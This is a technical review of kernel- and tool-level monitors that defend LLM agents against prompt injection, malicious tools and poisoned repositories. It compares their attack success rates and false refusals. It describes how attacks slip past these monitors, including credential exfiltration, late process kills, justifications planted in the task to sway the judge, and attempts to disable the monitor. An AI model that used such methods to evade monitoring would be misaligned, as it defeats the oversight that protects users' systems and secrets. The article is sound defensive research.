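One attack in *AgentBouncer* shows how a process can be killed too late to prevent harm. The attacker supplies a tool that correctly checks whether a code patch is well formed, but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. AgentSentinel's model flagged the deletion as unsafe, but AgentSentinel killed the process only after the file had been deleted.

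A late kill is at least as serious for credentials, because an API key can leave the machine in one short message.

### Four checks before a call runs

AgentBouncer uses seccomp, a Linux facility that can pause selected system calls and hand them to another program for a decision. In the tested version, the agent's tools run in a container separate from that program, so they can't switch it off. AgentBouncer reduces each call to an operation, a target and, for files, whether the call reads or writes. It then goes through four checks and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

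1. An exact cache holds the model's earlier decisions from the same run. If the model has already ruled on an identical request, that answer stands.
2. Preset rules cover what almost any task needs, such as running standard system programs. The tested version had 60 permissions and no prohibitions, though users can add some.
3. A second cache holds wider permissions. When the model allows a request, it can extend the permission to everything in the same folder or under the same web address. One decision can then cover all the temporary files that a test run creates.
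4. A language model decides anything that remains.

Because of this order, a wider permission can't override an earlier refusal or a preset prohibition. Both caches last only one run, since the next task may justify different access.

The first three checks make the design practical. An average harmless task required 28,167 decisions. The preset rules made 96.69% of them and the caches 3.28%, leaving 7.8 decisions for the model. Asking the model about every decision would have taken about 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

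### Necessity and safety

The model judges whether the task and the current tool call need each request, and whether the request is safe. It refuses any unsafe request, however necessary it seems, and allows safe requests that are clearly necessary. For other requests, the less obvious the need, the more certain the model has to be that the request is safe.

Suppose a tool tries to add a line to the file that a user's command shell runs at startup. The edit is necessary if the user asked the agent to change the shell's search path. If the user asked it to update a README file, the edit is unnecessary, and the model should refuse it because attackers can use startup files to run their own code.

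The model makes these judgments from the user's task, the tool call, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for the call. AgentBouncer does not give it the tool's output, which is where indirect prompt injections usually arrive.

A refused program receives an ordinary permission error, and the rest of the tool call can continue. AgentBouncer also adds a note about the refusal to the tool's output. Such explanations can make an honest agent much more likely to comply. In tests of ActPlane, agents went on to comply after 97.7% of detected rule violations when the system explained the rule, but after 31.4% when it gave a generic refusal.

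### Reading network requests through a proxy

The system call for a connection contains only an address and a port, so AgentBouncer blocks all connections except those within the machine and those to its own proxy, a program that relays network traffic. The proxy decrypts each web request and reads its full URL, method and body, and the request then goes through the same four checks.

In one attack, a script read a configuration file and tried to send it to an outside server. The model allowed the read in three of the four versions, since reading that file is harmless by itself, but it refused the upload in all four.

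For connections that don't use web protocols, the model receives only the destination and port. In the first section's example, where a script contacts an internal database, it would probably receive the database's address but none of the queries. The proxy also reduces privacy, because the bodies of some requests go to the company that hosts the judging model. *AgentBouncer* suggests that users with sensitive projects run an open-weight model themselves.

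### 340 attacks by four routes

AgentBouncer's developers tested it with 85 attack goals, based on an existing collection of risky code called RedCode-Exec. The goals included sending data to an attacker's server, opening a remote-control connection and changing sensitive files. The developers paired each goal with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with hidden tests that check the agent's solution. While the agent worked on the issue, the attacker tried to get harmful code to run by one of four routes:

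- A prompt injection in the task description told the agent to run a harmful command.
- A malicious tool did its advertised job and silently carried out the attack as well.
- A poisoned environment contained a harmful script, and an injected instruction presented the script as a required check.
- A poisoned repository carried out the attack when the agent ran the project's tests or loaded its code.

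Pairing every goal with every route gave 340 attacks. An attack counted as successful if automatic checks found its effect, such as a changed file or a request arriving at the attacker's server. The table gives attack success rates and, for runs without an attack, the share of harmless tool calls that each defence caused to fail.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Poisoned environment | Poisoned repository | All attacks | Harmless calls failed |
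|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.41% | – |
| Llama Guard on the first prompt | 50.59% | 100% | 87.06% | 98.82% | 84.12% | – |
| Drift | 34.12% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.53% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.47% | 50.59% | 25.88% | 42.35% | 33.82% | 2.48% |
| AgentSpec | 5.88% | 89.41% | 0% | 20.00% | 28.82% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 0% | 12.94% | 15.29% | 17.65% | 11.47% | 71.57% |
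| AgentBouncer | 12.94% | 7.06% | 15.29% | 7.06% | 10.59% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer let through 36 attacks and AgentSentinel let through 115, a difference far too large to be due to chance. AgentBouncer differed by only three attacks from Llama Guard run on each tool call, so the two are about equally secure, but they differ greatly in usefulness.

### What the trajectory-only defences missed

AgentSentinel and AgentBouncer were the only defences in the table that could monitor what happened inside a tool. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, checked either the first prompt or each tool call before it ran. Drift uses a language model to write a plan for the task, then checks the agent's tool calls against that plan. AgentSpec checks tool calls against fixed rules.

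Drift stopped about two-thirds of the prompt injections and none of the other 255 attacks. When the agent called a malicious tool or ran the tests in a poisoned repository, the trajectory contained only normal work. In the poisoned environment, the instruction to run the script was visible, but Drift had included it in the plan and so enforced it.

Two of the defences achieved lower rates by refusing a lot of harmless work. Llama Guard refused so many tool calls that the agent solved only 1.18% of its tasks when no attack was present, compared with 71.47% without a defence. AgentSpec stopped every attack in the poisoned environment because one of its rules refused any use of Python. Coding agents need Python all the time, so the agent had to submit mostly untested code. The same rules missed most of the malicious tools, whose names and arguments looked normal.

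Two more experiments found the same blind spot in defences that judge only tool calls. Hu and colleagues removed the system tracing from AgentSentinel and left the model to judge tool calls alone. The average share of scenarios it handled correctly fell from 79.6% to 29.2%. Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 coding sessions to compare ActPlane with three defences that work on tool calls. Those three scored close to zero when a violation was hidden behind an innocent-looking program. The violations were breaches of project rules, such as saving code changes without running the tests, rather than attacks, but the blind spot is the same. All three groups that found it were testing their own systems, though they used different test sets.

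### Why AgentSentinel let a third of the attacks through

In 24 of the 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process but the attack still took full effect. In another 37, it stopped the attack after a partial effect, such as a truncated request reaching the attacker. *AgentBouncer* describes those 37 as blocked. Counting them as successful attacks would raise the attack success rate against AgentSentinel from 33.82% to about 45%. This stricter count may be fairer for stolen credentials, because a truncated message can still contain the key.

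But only 24 of AgentSentinel's 115 failures were due to late kills. Even if every kill had come in time, about 27% of the attacks would still have succeeded, well above AgentBouncer's rate.

Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the information each model received. AgentSentinel's model gets no web address or request body, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer's model made that mistake twice. AgentSentinel also let through 16 of 20 attacks that killed an unrelated background program, because those actions never reached its model. However, Hu and colleagues list a probe for such actions, so different settings might have caught some of them.

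Hu and colleagues' own results look much better. They wrote 60 attack scenarios, which succeeded 87% of the time on average against undefended agents. AgentSentinel handled 79.6% of the scenarios correctly on average, from 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo as both agent and judge to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It missed attacks in only 4.2% of scenarios. Wrongful refusals were more common, at 10.8%. (The paper's table of definitions swaps false positives and false negatives, but the examples in its text make clear which is which.)

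Many of those refusals involved installing software. AgentSentinel, with GPT-4o as the judge, blocked one agent from installing a program it needed to extract text from a PDF. It then blocked the agent from building the program from source code, and the agent gave up.

The miss rates of 4.2% and 33.82% come from different attacks and different models. Hu and colleagues also scored whether the monitor refused the harmful operations, whereas AgentBouncer's developers checked whether the operations took effect. A kill that came after the agent deleted a file could therefore count as a success in the first test and a failure in the second.

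AgentBouncer's developers ran the comparison themselves and used a coding agent, whereas AgentSentinel was built for agents that operate a whole computer. The reasons for the failures make the ranking plausible, but the size of AgentBouncer's lead needs an independent test.

### The price of asking first

Without an attack, AgentBouncer added about 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model costs to the average task, which otherwise took about 60 seconds. AgentSentinel called its model about 64 times per task and added around three and a half minutes. AgentBouncer's delay matters little for an agent that works unattended, but it would annoy a developer waiting for an answer.

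AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result, because many programs can continue after a refusal. A command that lists files, for example, prints the owners' ID numbers if it can't open the system file that contains their names. AgentSentinel can only kill a process, so every one of its false alarms made a tool call fail. The agent usually recovered by trying again, and its success on the tasks didn't suffer.

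The refusals would be less useful as alerts. AgentSentinel's 36 false positives, at a rate of 2.48%, imply about 17 tool calls per task. With that many calls per task and AgentBouncer's rate of 3.42%, a company that ran 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have almost 600 wrongly refused tool calls to read through.

In another test, AgentBouncer ran without the language model and refused everything that the preset rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but 13.91% of harmless tool calls failed and the share of tasks solved fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. The agent could no longer write to the repository it was supposed to repair.

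The 60 preset permissions therefore let no attacks through, and all 36 successful attacks in the main test depended on permissions the model had granted. The model also granted the permissions that made the agent useful. If an agent has a narrow, fixed job, a company might be able to write those permissions in advance and do without the model, but a coding agent that works on whatever issue comes next needs a more flexible approach.

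The results don't seem to depend on a particular model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, 7.65% of attacks succeeded and 0.40% of harmless calls failed.

### Single steps that look harmless

Most of the 36 successful attacks had goals that were not clearly malicious, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without doing anything further with it. An agent often has good reason to read configuration files, and the model judges each request as it comes. One "attack" read a kernel setting that contains only the size of a block of reserved memory. No attack succeeded by any route for 11 of the 17 kinds of goal, and the model reliably refused obvious harm such as overwriting cloud credentials.

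Some of the successful attacks exposed real gaps. The model sees which file a program is trying to write to but not the text, and 5 of 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell's startup file succeeded. Two other attacks succeeded because the model had earlier granted too broad a permission. The developers suggest showing the model more context, such as the text of each write, rather than using a stricter threshold, which would also block necessary work.

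Even the full text may not help if the harm comes later. *AgentBouncer* acknowledges that code an agent leaves for a later build job may not look unsafe when the agent writes it. The suspected tampering with Cline's build cache is an example.

Attackers can also influence the judge. The two routes that put a justification in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other two, because the model tended to treat the attacker's request as part of what the user wanted. Hu and colleagues tried five attacks aimed at AgentSentinel itself with each of four models. Three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all against GPT models. AgentBouncer's developers report no attacks designed specifically to fool its judge.

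Nearly all the attacks that *AgentBouncer* describes harm the agent's machine or send data out of it. None uses the agent's credentials to enter another system. In the first section's example, AgentBouncer's proxy could pass the request for the deployment role to the model, and a model told that the task was to repair tests would have good reason to refuse it. If the user had asked for a software release, the same request would look necessary and safe, even if the attacker had chosen what to release.

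## Argus: comparing an agent's actions with its user's request

When AgentBouncer's rules and caches don't cover a request, its judge decides whether the user's task justifies it. Argus, a Linux monitor from November 2026, first turns the task into a list of permissions, then checks the agent's system calls against it. It calls a model for only some of the actions that the list doesn't cover. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* presents Argus and ORBIT, a benchmark that Argus's developers built to test it.

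### Permissions from the user's own words

Argus must identify the user's request without relying on the agent's account of it. Like AgentSight, it copies the messages that the agent sends to its model, just before they are encrypted. Those messages contain the user's request, but also everything the agent has read, and some agent software labels tool output with the user role. Argus therefore accepts a passage as the user's only if the same text came in through a channel that it can observe in the kernel: the agent's command line, its terminal or standard input, or a local socket that an administrator has configured. Text from a web page or bug report that the agent opens doesn't arrive through these channels. If the user types a follow-up instruction, Argus adds it to the request.

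A language model then reads only the accepted text and lists the files and hosts named there, along with what the text asks the agent to do with them. The agent can be given the right to read, modify or delete a file, and to send data to a host. Argus discards any file or host whose name doesn't appear word for word in the user's text, and any right to modify or delete that the text doesn't explicitly support. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it.

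Most tasks also require access that the user never mentions. The agent may read and modify everything in its working directory, and delete files it created there. The administrator can also allow routine hosts and folders, such as the Python package registry and the temporary folder.

Argus takes no permissions from the agent's conversation. A model often repeats what it has read, so if a web page contains an instruction to upload a file to some server, the agent's next message might name that server. A monitor that took permissions from the conversation would then allow the injected upload.

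*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) had already described a similar approach at Google. A model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and trusted facts, such as the names of the user's folders, and ordinary code enforces the policy. The paper also identifies a basic weakness, which is that the policy model isn't allowed to read the emails the agent handles. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the necessary files and addresses appear only in that email. Argus leaves such cases to a second model.

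### Three checks

Argus lets the agent read files, start programs and write in its working directory without waiting, though it may check these actions afterwards. It holds operations in the kernel if they would send data over the network, change files outside the permitted folders, or delete or replace files that existed before the session. It also stops the agent from sending signals, such as an order to quit, to processes outside the agent's own process tree.

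If the kernel already has a matching permission, the operation goes ahead at once. Otherwise, Argus applies up to three checks:

1. **Exact match.** Argus compares the file path, as the program gave it, with the names in the user's request.
2. **Resolved path or address.** It works out which file the path really leads to, or which network address a named host currently has, and compares the result with the permissions.
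3. **Language-model judge.** A separate model receives the user's request, the operation, the chain of programs behind it and any sensitive files involved. It has to find the operation consistent with the request, with a confidence of at least 0.7.

The first two checks are fixed rules, so the wording of an injection can't change their results. The judge is more vulnerable because file names and program arguments can contain the attacker's text. Argus shortens each of these strings to 512 bytes and tells the judge to treat any instruction in them as evidence of an injection. If the judge doesn't answer in time, Argus treats the operation as forbidden.

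Argus sends the judge only some of the actions that the permissions don't cover. For example, when the agent reads an ordinary file that the user didn't name, Argus just logs the read.

### Following a credential through pipes and files

Each step of a theft can pass these checks on its own. For example, the agent might read a credential, pack it into an archive and upload the archive to a host on the administrator's list. Argus connects such steps by taint tracking, which spreads marks between processes and files much as Agent-Warden does.

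Argus has a list of sensitive files, including SSH keys, AWS credentials and the settings files where developers often keep passwords, and it marks any process that opens one. Unlike Agent-Warden's marks, these marks also travel through pipes.

A marked process may send data freely to destinations that the user named, but it needs the judge's approval for any other host, even one on the administrator's list. The judge is also told which sensitive files the process's data may have come from.

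The agent receives the output of its commands through a pipe, so if one command prints a credential, Argus marks the agent and every program it starts for the rest of the session. This approach is coarse, but a finer one would be difficult. Cai (2026) argues in *Ghost in the Agent* that conventional taint tracking fails for language models because it follows data through a program's memory, whereas an agent's data passes through a model's reasoning. Argus avoids this problem by treating everything the agent does after seeing the credential as a possible leak. As a result, even an agent with a good reason to read a key then needs the judge's approval for every host the user didn't name.

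### From a failing test to a stolen cloud key

Argus's developers illustrate the whole process with an example. A user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder, and a file that the agent reads contains hidden instructions to upload an AWS credential to an outside host.

| Action | What Argus does |
|---|---|
| Python reads the test file | Allows it, since the file isn't sensitive |
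| Python edits the program's code | Allows it, since the file is in the project folder |
| The package installer contacts the Python registry | Allows it, since the host is on the list and the process has no mark |
| `cat`, a program that prints files, opens the AWS credentials | Marks the process |
| `cat` pipes the credentials to `curl`, a program that transfers data | Marks `curl` as well |
| `curl` tries to connect to the outside host | Holds the connection and applies the three checks |

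The connection fails all three checks. The user's request doesn't name the host, the host's address matches no permission, and the judge finds that uploading a credential the user didn't mention doesn't fit the task. By this point a program has read the key, but the key hasn't gone to the attacker's host.

Argus then kills `curl` and any processes `curl` has started, but leaves the agent running. The agent sees that a command failed and can return to the test. Ending the whole session would discard the agent's work and let anyone who could plant text in a file stop the agent at will.

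Letting the agent continue is also risky, because the injected text is still in its context and the agent may try again. Argus therefore allows ten interventions per session, then shuts the agent down. Its kills come in time, unlike some of AgentSentinel's, because a held system call doesn't run until Argus approves it.

### Four models on ORBIT

ORBIT contains 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, all for a simple agent that runs real shell commands. In most of the attacks, the agent reads the malicious instructions in a source such as a web page, a log or a search result. ORBIT determines whether an attack succeeded by checking for a particular trace, such as a file or a network request, instead of relying on Argus's alerts.

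Argus's developers ran each scenario five times with each of four models and counted an attack as successful if any of the five runs succeeded. This standard is strict because an attack that worked 13% of the time would be counted as successful about half the time.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
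| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 improved most, though by slightly less than the table shows. Its 38.9% attack rate covers all 126 scenarios, whereas the other attack rates exclude 15 in which the attacker tries to disable the monitor. Without those 15, the per-suite results give 44.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the attacks on its own, so Argus had few left to stop.

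The false alarms disrupted the agents' work little, because each one usually blocked only a single command. With Argus running, all four models completed at least 96.8% of the users' tasks while under attack. The false alarms would be a bigger problem for a security team that received them as alerts. Argus raised an alert in more than a quarter of GLM-5.2's harmless runs, including all those involving web content. The two false-alarm rates of zero are encouraging, but with only 43 harmless scenarios, the true rate could still be almost 7%.

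No attack disabled Argus, although it detected only 60% of GLM-5.2's attempts and 73% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Six other scenarios tested its rules for allowing connections. With every model except Claude Opus 4.7, three of the six attacks succeeded, no better than without Argus. These are the only scenarios in ORBIT that target those rules, and six are too few to estimate a success rate.

Newer models than these four were already available when the results appeared. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tested another monitor with GPT-6.2 Sol that same month. A newer model might refuse more injections, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, or it might be better at carrying out the ones it accepts, so the ORBIT figures may not apply to newer models.

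### When an attack looks like normal work

The results behind these averages differ widely by type of attack. The next table gives attack success without and with Argus for the three models that were vulnerable without it.

| Attack | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands found in documentation | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| Stealing credentials | 100% → 26.7% | 0% → 0% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
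| Leaking diagnostics from build logs | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.7% | 80% → 20% |
| Following instructions in a local file | 100% → 53.3% | 100% → 53.3% | 100% → 80% |
| Following instructions on a web page | 100% → 53.3% | 100% → 60% | 86.7% → 80% |
| Following instructions in search results | 100% → 80% | 100% → 66.7% | 100% → 60% |

In the first two rows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 refused nearly everything without Argus, so their low rates are weak evidence of how well Argus works. The GPT-5.1 results are more informative. With that model, Argus stopped all 15 attacks that ran commands and 11 of the 15 credential thefts. These attacks tend to start unexpected programs or contact unexpected hosts, which is easy to see in system calls.

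The last three rows are harder because agents routinely read files, run searches and fetch pages. The fixed checks therefore provide little evidence, and the result depends more on the judge. In these tests the judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than any of the agents. A stronger judge might have done better, but Argus's developers didn't try one.

Argus also performs poorly when the attacker's text is in the task itself, because it treats the task as the user's own words. With GPT-5.1, 14 of 15 such attacks succeeded. Argus's threat model excludes attacks by the user, so it was not designed to stop these. But a company can accidentally put a stranger's text in the task, as Cline did with its triage agent's prompt. If such a prompt reached an agent through one of Argus's trusted channels, Argus would treat the stranger's instructions as the user's request.

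### Argus and CaMeL

Argus's developers also compared it with other defences, using GPT-5.1 as the agent. Two of these only changed the prompt. One put tool output between markers, the other told the model to ignore instructions in tool output, and over 96% of attacks still succeeded. DataSentinel, a classifier that screens documents before the agent reads them, lowered the attack success rate to 77.8% but flagged 20.9% of harmless runs.

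CaMeL came closest to Argus. It makes the agent write its plan as a restricted program and runs that program in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. Of the 126 attacks, 57 (45.2%) got past CaMeL and 49 (38.9%) got past Argus, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Argus stopped all 15 attacks that tried to disable the monitor. If more than eight of those 15 got past CaMeL, then CaMeL did better than Argus on the other 111.

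Argus and CaMeL differ much more clearly in usefulness. The agent completed 98.2% of its tasks with Argus and 77.0% with CaMeL. Argus can also attach to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the software that runs the agent.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* presents an attach time of about 21 milliseconds as evidence of low overhead. This is a one-off delay, and the evaluation doesn't report the more important figure, which is how long held operations wait for the judge.

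### How much lateral movement Argus could stop

Argus runs only on Linux, and each copy follows one agent's process tree on one machine. If several agents pass work to one another through network connections, message queues or shared storage, Argus can't link their actions. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who does harm using only operations that the user or administrator has authorised.

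In the first section's example, a coding agent runs a malicious script while repairing tests. Argus would mark the script when it opened the cloud key, then hold the connection to the internal database because the user never mentioned that database. The judge would have good reason to refuse the connection, so Argus could stop the first network hop.

Argus would be less useful against the change to the deployment role, because the judge's record omits the contents of the request. It contains only the destination, which is the agent's usual cloud provider, and the programs behind the connection. If the user had named the provider's address, the request wouldn't reach the judge at all. The last step takes place on the remote MCP server, so Argus would observe only the agent's connection to it.

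Argus may help most before lateral movement begins, by keeping credentials on the machine so that nobody can use them elsewhere. ORBIT supports this only indirectly, because none of its nine groups of attacks is aimed at entering another system.

Host-based permissions are also broad. Argus keeps only the host from a web address, so a request that names one GitHub repository permits the agent to send data anywhere on GitHub, where the Nx malware uploaded its victims' secrets.

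Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose narrower permissions. Their system, IntentCap, controls which source may fill in each part of an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a particular repository, but hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository instead. The PDF may supply text for the issue, but only the user's request may supply the repository, so IntentCap blocks the change. The permission covers one issue and expires after use.

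IntentCap accepted no unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks. When the researchers made it trust all sources equally, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. The replays support the rule about sources, but they don't show how well IntentCap would protect a live agent. Its developers leave testing that and measuring delay to future work.

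### Who writes the policy

Developers can decide what ordinary software needs to access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent often has only a user with a task, and that user may know little about security. Argus addresses this by treating the user's request as the policy. Three other systems that check system calls rely on someone other than the user to set the policy.

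| System | Who writes the rules | What limits a bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Argus | A model, from the user's words | Each permission needs support in the user's text |
| ActPlane | An agent, often the one doing the work | The agent can't weaken rules loaded before it starts |
| ContractWarden | A model proposes them | A person decides on every one |
| ClawLess | A developer or operator | A program checks them against general principles |

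ActPlane lets agents write rules because the rules often depend on details of the project. For example, enforcing "Run the tests before committing" requires knowing which command runs the tests. ActPlane's developers examined instruction files from 64 software projects and found that about 74% of the rules a system could observe needed this kind of context. A compromised agent could write itself lenient rules, but the rules loaded before it started would still apply.

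Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks that called for something unsafe, such as sending out credentials. A separate agent wrote the rules from the task description before the working agent began. Without ActPlane, the working agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. Some of the other 28 happened inside a service, as an upload or a change to a database, where ActPlane's sensors couldn't detect them. The same gap would help an attacker who moves into another system. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

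*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a person make the final decision. For each listed file or folder, the person can allow access, deny it, or let the agent read it but then cut off the agent's network access. This network restriction spreads through files and pipes in much the same way as Argus's marks. ContractWarden passed all 570 test runs (19 scripted tests, each repeated 30 times). These runs show that the kernel reliably enforces the person's choices, but they don't show whether people choose well.

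ContractWarden protects only what is on the list, and its restriction can spread to programs that never used the sensitive data. It also can't make exceptions for particular hosts, so the no-network option doesn't suit a cloud key that the agent must use online.

Another drawback of relying on people is that they tire of being asked for approval. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Their system, Flowsh, tracks untrusted and confidential data using labels that someone configures in advance, and it asks for approval only when an action breaks a rule about where that data may go.

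With an approver who never made a mistake, Flowsh completed 88.2% of office-type tasks and asked 1.2 times per completed task. A permissive sandbox that had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee completed 96.1% but asked 6.7 times. With nobody to ask, Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks, even though Kim and colleagues gave the attacker full control of the model's output after each injection. But it completed only 58.8% of the harmless tasks, mainly because it blocked network requests and tool calls that an approver would have allowed. Argus avoids much of this loss by letting a model decide which exceptions to allow, but the model makes some mistakes.

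*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious, so the agent has no part in writing its rules. It expresses policies in formal logic, and a solver (a program that tests logical statements) checks them for violations of general principles, such as the requirement that downloaded scripts run only in a sandbox. Rules can also depend on earlier events, for example by blocking outgoing data once the agent has read a sensitive file.

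ClawLess has a permission called "Visible" that lets an agent use a key without reading it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that could do this by keeping the key and carrying out approved requests for the agent. Lu and colleagues report no measurements for ClawLess, and Jin and colleagues describe a prototype and a test plan. An agent that never sees a key can't leak it, but a hijacked agent could still ask the broker for anything the rules permit.

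## TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry: learning an agent's normal behaviour

Argus and similar systems rely on a person or a model to define what an agent may do. Anomaly detection learns this from the agent's history instead. A company collects ordinary runs of one agent and works out which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what data. It then flags new runs that depart from this baseline. TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry both apply this method to tool calls. Neither monitors what happens inside a tool, so both would miss a hidden copy like the one in postmark-mcp.

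### How TraceAegis turns past runs into rules

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with an agent that directs patients to the right department of a clinic. The agent calls one tool for a list of recognised symptoms and another to match the patient's symptoms to departments. It then calls a separate tool for each recommended department to get instructions for the visit. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the input, output and order of the calls. TraceAegis needs only this record, so a company can use it without seeing the agent's prompt or reasoning.

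TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has in any recorded run, and TraceAegis then adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. Take two runs for patients who need the same two departments:

- symptoms → matching → orthopaedics → psychiatry
- symptoms → matching → psychiatry → orthopaedics

Each department comes third in one of the runs, so TraceAegis puts both on level 3 and ignores their order. It then splits the runs into units with one tool from each level, such as "symptoms → matching → orthopaedics". A later patient may need a new combination of departments, but the units will still be familiar.

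A language model then writes a rule for each kind of unit. If knee pain led to an orthopaedics visit in one run and arm pain led to one in another, the rule accepts either symptom as a reason for the visit.

TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains any unit that has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks their data against the rules. This check should flag a run in which the agent directs a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if it called the usual tools in the usual order.

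When the runs were not split, the rules for several departments became mixed together, and accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 96.5% to 70.8%.

### What TraceAegis caught

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. In half of the abnormal runs, an improper request or a malicious tool response led to an unfamiliar sequence, such as searching the file system for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong data, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

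The table shows the results with five language models.

| Model used by TraceAegis | Clinic: recall | Clinic: false positive rate | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3% | 93.3% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 8% | 93.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.7% | 9% | 93.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0% | 16% | 86.3% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 36% | 71.3% | 22% |

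Liu and colleagues don't report false positive rates. The rates in the table are estimates based on their precision, recall and accuracy figures, which are consistent with a test on 300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs.

The baseline clearly helped. When DeepSeek-V3 judged the clinic runs without it, recall was only 77.7% and the false positive rate was about 5%.

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. It caught only 64 to 130 of the 150 runs that combined a familiar sequence with the wrong data, depending on the model. The second kind is closer to credential misuse through an agent's usual tools. But many of these test cases, such as the psychiatry referral, are mistakes that could happen without an attacker.

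Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, where staff posed as attackers and targeted an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. Hidden content in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking the code at runtime, or replaced a web address with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 such anomalies, or 94.3%. The paper doesn't report how many of this agent's normal runs TraceAegis flagged. All three agents follow fairly fixed workflows, which are the easiest to learn.

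### Where each value came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of where the agent got its data. For every argument in a tool call, the agent must report whether the value came from the user's request or from an earlier tool's output. Agent-Sentry treats some tools as trusted, such as the user's own contact list, and others as untrusted, such as the inbox, where outsiders can put text.

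Agent-Sentry checks actions that have outside effects, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and can block them before they run. It uses up to three checks:

1. **Pattern.** A classifier looks at the calls that led to the action and at the sources of its arguments. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on as ambiguous.
2. **Known values.** Agent-Sentry has a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs. It allows an ambiguous action if its values are on the list and come from a trusted source this time.
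3. **Language-model judge.** For anything still undecided, a model reads the user's request, the action and short excerpts from the untrusted data behind it.

Agent-Sentry's classifier has two versions. The main one uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to weigh 17 measurements such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources. The simpler one combines 11 hand-written tests into rules. Both learn from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so Agent-Sentry is not purely an anomaly detector. *Skynet* (2026) describes a newer detector that learns from harmless runs alone and can score a run after each step.

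Agent-Sentry treats some arguments as sensitive, including passwords, SSH keys and the email addresses of new collaborators on a code repository. It could therefore catch an injected attempt to give an outsider lasting access to a company's code.

The reported sources are less reliable, because the model that reports them may already be following an attacker's instructions. Agent-Sentry looks for the value in both the claimed source and untrusted text that the agent read earlier. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these searches reduce Agent-Sentry's dependence on the agent's report but don't remove it.

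### Held-out runs and full coverage

The tests use seven agents from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks for prompt injection. The agents do work such as banking, shopping and managing GitHub repositories. The benchmarks' original tasks produced only 126 harmless runs and 544 successful attacks, so Sequeira and colleagues generated a larger set of 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 attacks.

Agent-Sentry's held-out results come from dividing the runs into five groups, fitting the system on four and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this for each group. The full-coverage results come from fitting the rule-based version on all the runs and testing it on the same runs. The table also includes CaMeL and Progent. Progent checks tool calls against a written policy of permitted tools and values.

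| Defence | Larger set: harmless runs allowed | Larger set: attacks blocked | Original tasks: harmless runs allowed | Original tasks: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, XGBoost, held-out | 96.4% | 96.8% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, held-out | 89.3% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, full coverage | 99.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
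| CaMeL | – | – | 31.0% | 99.3% |

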